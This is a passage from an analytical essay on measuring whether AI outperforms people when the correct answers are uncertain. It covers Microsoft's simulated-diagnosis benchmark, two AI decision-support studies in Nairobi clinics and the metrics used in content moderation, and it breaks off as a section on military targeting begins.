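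Microsoft's researchers avoided this problem by having a language model invent the missing results. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated patients and had doctors and AI systems diagnose them.

### How the simulation works

Each case opens with two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs had not helped. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

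A language model that the researchers call the gatekeeper has the full case file and answers each request. It gives a test result only if someone orders that specific test, so a request for "blood work" is too vague. It doesn't interpret results or offer hints. When the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the rest of the case and presents it like any other. The researchers first tried replying "Not Available", but this revealed which tests the real doctors had not thought worth ordering.

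Each round of questions is charged as a $300 doctor's visit, and each test has a price based on a large American health system's 2023 price list. At the end, another language model compares the diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient would receive largely the same care as under the published diagnosis.

### One model in five roles

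Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has an ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. A "challenger" looks for evidence against the leading theory, a "steward" objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a "checklist" doctor checks for invalid test orders and inconsistent reasoning. The panel debates, then asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

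In one case, a patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the roles, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it. MAI-DxO then reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

The preprint gives these averages, with o3 as the model in every version of MAI-DxO:

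| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians were generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked only on the 56 newest cases, and the best of them got 41% right.

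A single panel without a budget was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Weaker models gained more from the roles. So with a strong model, most of the lead over the doctors comes from the model itself, and the roles mainly save money.

### Letting the doctors look things up

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori announced that the system's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians. But Nori and colleagues barred those physicians from using a search engine or any other outside help, because the cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answer.

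The final version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It added a second set of cases, from the records of 325 emergency patients, and included doctors who could consult reference materials. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
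|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% (with references) |
| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that doctors without references scored 22% on the journal cases, close to the preprint's figure. Textbooks and internet searches seem to have raised doctors' scores by about 14 percentage points. The system scored about four times as high as doctors without these references and 2.3 times as high as doctors with them, which is still a lead of 47 points. Searches may also have inflated the doctors' scores if any of them found the published cases.

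### Which side the simulation favours

Every patient in the journal's cases has a serious and often rare condition. Doctors in an ordinary clinic learn to expect common and harmless causes. The simulation penalises that habit, which probably favours the AI.

Suppose 10,000 people see a doctor about tiredness, and ten of them have a rare disease. An AI finds eight of the ten but also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 2% of the others, or about 200 people. A doctor finds four and wrongly diagnoses about 20. On a test built only from the ten sick people, the AI would score 80% and the doctor 40%. In the clinic, the AI would find four more cases than the doctor but also raise about 180 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on the loss ratio.

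Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives. The emergency cases in the final version are more typical of ordinary practice, and the gap on them is smaller, at 34 points. But they include only patients whom doctors had admitted, which leaves out the many who go home with nothing serious. The correct answers also come from the hospital's records, so if the hospital's doctors misdiagnosed a patient, a correct diagnosis would count as wrong.

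The invented test results are guesses about unseen outcomes, much like the imputed behaviour of jailed defendants in the bail studies. Because the gatekeeper has the final diagnosis on file, the results it invents may point to that diagnosis more clearly than real results would. This would help both sides, but especially the side that orders more tests that the real doctors didn't order.

The researchers had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. These reviewers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away. With no leaks in 508 replies, the true leak rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The physicians diagnosing the cases made about 14 requests per case, so a leak might occur in up to 8% of cases, far too few to explain a gap of 47 points. The reviewers could not check whether an invented result matched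 what the test would have shown, because nobody had done the test.

The models might also have seen the published cases in their training data, which would favour the AI. To test this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on memorised cases. Researchers would need newer cases to repeat the check on newer models.

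Comparing the AI with generalists also favours the AI. A generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues agree that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with a hospital team, but they did not test one. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and each case got only about 12 minutes. The comparison with generalists is more realistic for patients at a remote clinic, where the doctor may have no specialist to call.

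Exchanging text also suits a language model better than a doctor, who normally sees how ill a patient looks and examines her. The gatekeeper's replies give examination findings in clinical language, so nobody has to notice a faint heart murmur or work out what a confused patient means. Its answers are also truthful, whereas a real patient might have denied drinking hand sanitiser. The researchers chose this format to measure accuracy and cost, and didn't test how well anyone communicates with patients.

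The model o3 graded the diagnoses, and MAI-DxO used the same model. To check for bias, physicians regraded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with only five of o3's 112 grades, and thought four of those were too strict.

The AI's lead on the journal's cases is probably real, since none of these biases seems large enough to explain it. The lack of healthy patients in those cases is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere, because a system that is excellent at finding rare diseases could still raise too many false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

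### What the tests would cost

With a budget, MAI-DxO spent about a fifth less than the physicians. The simulated bill ends with the diagnosis, so it excludes the cost of treating someone for the wrong disease. This understates what the physicians, who were less accurate, would cost. The bill also excludes waiting times, discomfort and the risks of the tests.

Language models seem to order a lot of tests unless they are told to economise. In the simulation, o3 with a simple prompt spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) covers 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. The savings in Microsoft's simulation may therefore depend on how a hospital sets up its system.

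### Notes about real patients

Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used the hospital records of real emergency patients. Smithsonian Magazine reports that o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, outperformed practising physicians using written documentation alone. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart. The model correctly suggested that this explained the patient's illness.

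These records were messier than a journal's teaching cases. But hospital staff had met the patients and written the notes, so the model's success depended partly on what the staff had noticed and recorded. The hospital had also already treated the patients, so the study couldn't show whether the model's diagnoses would have improved their care.

### AI advice in Nairobi's clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a language model during real patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, which worked on the study with OpenAI, which paid for it. The study compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, whereas Microsoft's simulation compared AI alone with doctors alone.

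Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of Kenya's primary care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each part of the patient's record as the clinician completed it. A green light meant no concerns, a yellow one offered advice, and a red one opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then ignore.

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, it ran silently, so the researchers could see what warnings those clinicians would have received. The two groups handled almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 of these visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about.

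The main results cover the period after the first month. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions in the paper.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

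When two of the physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether there had been an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. Such random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it is not a reason to dismiss the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the records. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician examines a child's ears but doesn't write it down, someone reading the notes can't tell that the examination took place. Some of the improvement may be better note-taking, especially in the first row of the table. Better notes are less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicines less often.

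The tool wasn't the only difference between the groups. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The 13% reduction came after this, so it reflects the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and the rankings. Clinicians with the tool also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for the others.

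### Why fewer errors need not mean better health

Penda called patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

Even a real improvement in care would have been hard to detect from these calls. By the panel's standard, more than half of the patients seen without AI received flawed treatment, yet over 95% of those who answered felt better within about a week. Most of the errors can't have much affected how patients felt by then, perhaps because many of the illnesses clear up on their own. Even if treatment errors had caused every poor recovery and were all equally harmful, reducing them by 13% would only have lowered the rate of poor recoveries from 4.3% to about 3.7%. The observed change was almost that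 large, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

Some benefits would also take longer to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might well have been gone by the follow-up call a week later, and his case would have counted as a success despite the missed defect.

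What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading measure of the care they received. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Some patients may have been disappointed to leave without an antibiotic they didn't need. A clinic that judged its clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

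### A trial that followed the patients

A second study at Penda measured patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and lost contact with only 90. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

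Researchers called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event, without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. The two discussed any disagreement, and a third member decided if they still couldn't agree.

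Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet by the trial's main estimate, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Neither result is statistically significant, but it is odd that they point in opposite directions.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients were in the group without AI, while at another, 1,088 of 1,489 were in the group with it. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

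| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 3,000 (2.8%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are in the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within clinics removes this problem, so the adjusted estimate deserves more weight than the raw percentages. That estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients for AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

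### Better decisions, with no clear effect on patients

As in the first study, physicians who reviewed the records preferred the care that clinicians gave with AI. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. This finding is in the headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure.

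Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in some more specific measures, namely whether clinicians used antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly and how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a benefit, but the results are a reason not to rely entirely on the overall ratings.

Clinicians also made limited use of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The physicians thought the clinician's choice of whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Patients might therefore have benefited more if clinicians had acted on the advice more often, though the trial can't show how much more.

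The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers had assumed AI would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 13% reduction, the proportion by which treatment errors fell in the first study, would take roughly 130,000 patients under otherwise similar assumptions. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial, partly because of the cost.

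There were 17 deaths or hospital admissions without AI and 14 with it, and the reviewers did not attribute any of them to the tool. This is reassuring but can't exclude rare harms. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI. Running the model cost four cents per patient, not counting building and maintaining the system.

The result also comes from a single private network that already checked the quality of its care, and from a model that was well behind the best ones by the time the trial was published. A newer model might give better advice, but some clinicians would still ignore its warnings, and some illnesses would still clear up whatever the advice.

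There is still little other evidence on patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues mention a Japanese pilot trial in which a language model helped clinicians write better notes, but note quality is again only a proxy for patients' health. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), a review of publications up to 2025, describes the effects of AI advice on patient outcomes as uncertain.

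Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) described the study as planned in late October, and there are no results yet. If the study includes emergency patients who turn out to have nothing serious, it could measure how often the system raises false alarms, which the journal's cases cannot show.

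## Content moderation: when reviewers disagree about the right answer

Selective labels are less of an obstacle in content moderation than in bail decisions, because reviewers can usually reread a deleted post. But they may disagree about whether deleting it was right.

A removal can count as "correct" because it follows the written policy, senior reviewers agree with it, the affected community accepts it, or it survives an appeal. Suppose a policy bans a slur without exception. Of 100 posts with the slur, 70 are attacks. In the other 30, people use the word about themselves, and their community doesn't mind. An AI that removes all 100 follows the policy every time but agrees with the community on only 70. A moderator who removes only the 70 attacks agrees with the community on all 100 but breaks the policy 30 times. Senior reviewers could side with either, depending on what they think the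 policy was meant to prevent. If the appeals body applies the policy as written, it will uphold any of the AI's removals.

### What appeals leave out

Counting successful appeals is an easy way to find mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions in two years under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. The platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. But people choose which decisions to appeal, so this doesn't mean 30% of all decisions were wrong.

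Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts. Users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 200. The known mistakes are 2% of all removals, but nobody has rechecked the other 9,500. Even if the platform decided every appeal correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. Neither extreme is plausible, but if 5% of the unappealed removals were mistakes, the total would be 675, more than three times the known number.

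An audit avoids this problem by picking removals at random, whether or not anyone appealed. If auditors recheck 400 of the 10,000 and find that 36 (9%) were wrong, the true rate is probably between 6% and 12%. The best estimate is 900 wrongful removals, of which appeals caught 200.

The audit should also be blind, because auditors who know that a post was removed may be inclined to agree with the removal. Mixing in posts that stayed up hides the original decision. If the audit compares AI with people, the auditors shouldn't know which of them made each decision.

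Users in the EU can also take disputes to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers both content that platforms removed and content they left up, and Davies (2026) puts the number of disputes at more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026. The centre is independent of the platforms, but the people who complain still select the cases. Its overturn rate should be interpreted carefully, because TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* indicates that the rate includes default rulings, made when a platform didn't send the disputed content.

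### One removal in ten

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, audits samples of the content it acts on. It calls the share of correct removals "precision". According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label each sampled item using the company's policies. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta doesn't say there whether the labelers know that the item was removed.

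Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures for precision (the share of removals that were correct), which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure counts the same mistakes as a share of everything posted, rather than everything removed. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

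An overall figure like this can hide large differences between types of content. Suppose a platform removes 100 million pieces of spam with 98% precision and 10 million violent threats with 80% precision. Overall precision is 96.4%. Applying that figure to the threats alone would give an estimate of about 360,000 wrongful removals, but the actual number is two million. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company avoids this by measuring precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes.

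The number of mistakes also falls when a platform removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (August 2025) announced that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Social Media Today had pointed out that an earlier 50% cut could also reflect less enforcement. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If precision stayed constant, mistakes would also fall by 74%. The two figures cover different regions, though, so the EU cut in moderation can't explain the US drop in mistakes.

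### Posts that stay up

An audit of removals can't find posts that a platform should have removed but didn't, so finding those takes a separate sample. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes one from Bluesky, a social network, in which two of the researchers labelled every post themselves. They judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, as were 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. At the second rate, 100,000 random posts would include about 2,700 unsafe ones.

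Large platforms usually sample views instead of posts, because a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody sees. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines prevalence as the share of all views that are of violating content. Prevalence is often so low that a simple random sample contains almost no violating content. If one view in 1,000 is of a violating post, reviewers who check 1,000 views will find about one.

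Reviewers can find more violations by checking suspicious content more often, and then correct their estimates for the uneven sampling. Suppose software rates 10,000 out of a million views as risky. Reviewers check 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They find 50 violations in the risky sample and one in the other sample.

| | Risky views | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
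| Checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 50 | 1 |
| Estimated violations in the whole group | 500 | 990 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,490 in a million, or about 0.15%. Two thirds of that comes from a single view, so the estimate is very uncertain. But if the reviewers had checked only the risky views, they would have missed everything the software overlooks.

Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method every day, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and its risk score, and is never zero. A language model then labels the sampled items, about 15 times faster than human reviewers and at less than a tenth of the cost. The resulting estimates of prevalence correlate only weakly with confirmed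 user reports, which suggests that user reports are a poor measure of how much violating content people see.

Even a very accurate labeller can badly overstate rare violations. If θ is the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the labeller catches and f the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags, then

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 1,000 views in a million are of violating content, and the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 900 real violations and 999 false ones, so the measured prevalence is nearly twice the true one.

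We can correct for this if we know both error rates:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in f. If we estimated f at 0.05% in this example, we would get a prevalence of about 0.16% instead of 0.10%. To estimate f, Pinterest needs people to label some of the same items, so the "true" prevalence still depends on human judgment about the policy.

Reviewers' judgments can also change. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but users may have seen no more nudity than before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.

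In the same announcement, from March 2026, Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. In its next enforcement report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The fall may be real, but if similar models both remove content and measure what remains, anything they all miss will be left out of the measurement too. Regular checks by people who don't see the models' answers would guard against this.

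### Error rates under European law

According to the European Commission, the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. These measures can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose software examines 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. It removes 600 of those, along with 200 acceptable posts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
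|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions / all posts | 99.4% |
| Precision | Correct removals / all removals | 75% |
| Recall | Correct removals / all violations | 60% |

If 1% of posts broke the rules, software that never removed anything would be 99% accurate. If 200 of a platform's 800 removals were wrong but only 40 of those were reversed on appeal, the platform could count only the reversals and report an error rate of 5% of removals, when the true rate is 25%. Error rates from different platforms are therefore comparable only if the platforms define the rates and find the errors in the same way.

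Software and people handle different posts, so comparing their rates wouldn't show which is better, even if the definitions were identical. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which gives the number of removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 and how many were automated.

| Type of violation | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
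| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All types | 23.8 million | 81% |

If software and people were both wrong on 2% of spam removals and 20% of bullying removals, then with Facebook's numbers for these two types, the software's overall error rate would be 2.3% and the people's would be 19%. The whole difference would come from the software handling most of the spam.

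"Automated" also covers more than AI. Facebook's software removes copies of material the platform has already judged to break its rules, and it limits how fast accounts can post. If a person wrongly removed the original, the software repeats that person's mistake when it deletes a copy.

### Meta's case for replacing reviewers

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that Meta would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI. By June, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), AI had replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta aimed to automate more than 90% by late 2026.

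In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares the AI with its most experienced reviewers and will switch to AI-first enforcement only where the AI has consistently done better than existing systems in all its tests. People still decide the most complex cases and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

Meta's strongest result is for adult sexual solicitation, where the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If both reviewed the same posts, the AI would be better no matter how much weight is given to missed violations relative to wrongful removals, because it would make fewer of both. But Meta doesn't say whether the posts were the same, how many there were, or who decided which ones broke the rules. An AI that scans every post will catch more than people who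 see only a selection, even if it is no better at judging each one.

The other results are weaker evidence about judgment. Meta says one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but the reviewers may never have seen those attempts. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%. That could well reflect a real improvement, but user reports are an unreliable measure of violations, as Pinterest's experience suggests. In December 2025, Meta had also said that language models detected celebrity impersonations better than its existing automation and human review, again without giving numbers.

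### People and models on the same videos

A published comparison, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), gives much more detail. Its models are now old, however, and its researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The study used 1,500 videos in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Trained reviewers and six AI models decided whether each video belonged in its category.

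| | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |

The reviewers did better overall. The first Gemini model missed slightly fewer videos than they did, but it raised more false alarms. The researchers counted a video as belonging to a category if the model answered yes to any one of several questions, which may partly explain the false alarms. All six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, but all six also recognised a clip of a fictional serial killer that a human reviewer had missed.

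The human score is probably too high. A senior colleague measured it by checking a sample of the reviewers' work. If the colleague could see the reviewers' answers, which seems likely, he or she may have accepted some doubtful ones. The models were also scored against the reviewers' own labels, with some corrections. This gave the reviewers a stronger form of the advantage that panel members had in the eye studies.

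More than half of the videos in the test were positive cases, but violations are rare on a real platform. The first Gemini model's figures imply false alarms on about 150 of the 677 other videos, or 23%. If that rate held where only 1% of videos were violations, about 24 out of every 25 videos it flagged would be false alarms. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because ordinary videos may be easier to clear than those in the test. Newer models may do much better, but testing them on the same labels would not resolve the doubts about the human score.

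### When the majority hides a disagreement

Suppose five people rate each of 100 comments as toxic or not, and the majority vote counts as the right answer. They all agree on 60 comments and split three to two on the other 40. An AI that always matches the majority scores 100%, but it agrees with the average rater on only 84% of comments (60 + 0.6 × 40).

Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness. In *The disagreement deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues try to separate this noise from people's settled opinions. They estimate how consistently each person would give the same answer if asked again, remove that much noise, and compare the AI with each person's settled opinion rather than with the majority opinion.

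A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each rater gives the opposite of her settled opinion 5% of the time, at random. She would then repeat her own answer 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so we could estimate the 5% by asking people to rate some comments twice. If the AI agrees with settled opinions a share s of the time, its agreement with the recorded answers is

0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.84

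which gives s = 0.88. The AI's score falls from 100% to 88%. Gordon and colleagues likewise found that the usual scores greatly overstate how well AI does on tasks such as detecting toxic comments.

A lower score may reflect disagreement among raters rather than a fault in the AI that engineers could fix. In the example, no system that gives one answer per comment could agree with more of the raters' answers, because this one already gives the majority answer every time. A human moderator has the same limit. To compare the two fairly, researchers must correct both scores for this limit, or the AI will look worse only because they held it to a stricter standard.

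### When one person accepts two answers

A rater may also think a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic, because the instructions are vague or the context is missing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Asking raters for a single answer hides it. Suppose raters who accept both answers choose "toxic" half the time.

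| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 20% | 35% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 50% | 65% |
| Both are reasonable | 30% | 0% |
| Raters who choose "toxic" if allowed one answer | 35% | 35% |
| Raters who accept "toxic" as reasonable | 50% | 35% |

When each rater gives only one answer, comments A and B look identical. But a platform that removes comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer would remove A and keep B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, you can't tell which answers raters would have accepted from the single answers they gave. The remedy is to let raters select every reasonable answer, or to add a "maybe" option and tell them when to use it.

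This affects comparisons with AI because models and people may handle doubtful cases differently. Suppose a model has exactly the same spread of opinion about comment A as the raters, but always answers "not toxic" when both answers are reasonable. It will call A toxic 20% of the time, while the raters do so 35% of the time, so it will seem to disagree with them.

The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a model by its agreement with single answers could lead to one that performed up to 30% worse than the model their own method chose. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when people gave single answers. Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers considered every answer people would accept.

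The toxicity result depends on an assumption about how many people who didn't answer "toxic" would also have accepted that answer. This had to be assumed because the original raters gave only single answers, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". An earlier draft of the paper varied the assumed share. At 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the decisions most consistent with people's, and at 30% or more, Mistral Small did. The example therefore shows convincingly that the ranking can change, but not which model was better.

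### One answer or a spread of opinion

A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, which is a good reason to insist on a single policy answer. People who post similar things should get similar treatment, and they need a rule they can read and appeal to. A vote among raters could also let a majority silence a minority whose way of speaking it dislikes. Pinterest uses a single answer when it measures prevalence. Its experts find that the content its model wrongly flags is usually close to the policy line, but they still count these flags as errors and use them to improve the model's instructions.

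A single answer makes a near-tie look the same as a unanimous verdict, which is a reason to report the distribution of judgments instead. A single answer can also depend heavily on who reviewed the post. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, decisions based on one person's rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. A distribution could also show whether the people a post is about judge it differently from everyone else, if enough of them are among the raters.

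A platform can collect the range of judgments and then apply a published cut-off. It might remove a post only if at least 70% of trained raters think the policy forbids it. The cut-off is a value judgment, like the loss ratio, and the platform could set it lower for threats than for insults.

Recording the spread would also make audits more useful. In the earlier example, auditors judged 36 of 400 removals to be wrong. If they were unanimous about ten and divided about 26, the ten are clear mistakes by whoever removed the posts, while many of the 26 may come from an unclear policy. If an AI made fewer of the clear mistakes than the human moderators, that would be good evidence that it was better at the job. If it did better only on the divided cases, a different group of auditors might reverse the result.

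## Military targeting: when the outcome is seldom investigated

After an airstrike, the evidence may lie under rubble in territory the attacker doesn't control, whereas moderators can reread a deleted post. The force that carried out the strike usually has the best records of it and decides whether to investigate. That makes it hard to tell how often people choose the wrong target, and therefore whether AI would choose better.

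A targeting decision involves three judgments: what an object is (a truck or a tank, for example), whether the people there are fighters or civilians, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander makes the third judgment, and the laws of war forbid the attack if the expected harm is excessive.

Identifying an object has a right answer. Researchers can inspect the object, or test people and software on pictures of known objects. A person's status is partly a matter of fact, such as whether he belongs to an armed group, and partly a legal question about which roles make someone a lawful target. Weighing civilian harm also has a factual part, because investigators can compare the harm a commander expected with the harm that followed. But no later fact settles whether the expected harm was excessive. The outcome depends partly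 on luck, so a reckless strike may hurt nobody, even though a lawful one may kill a passer-by.

Targeting also has selective labels. If a commander spares a house, usually nobody finds out whether there were fighters inside.

### How an air force checks its own strikes

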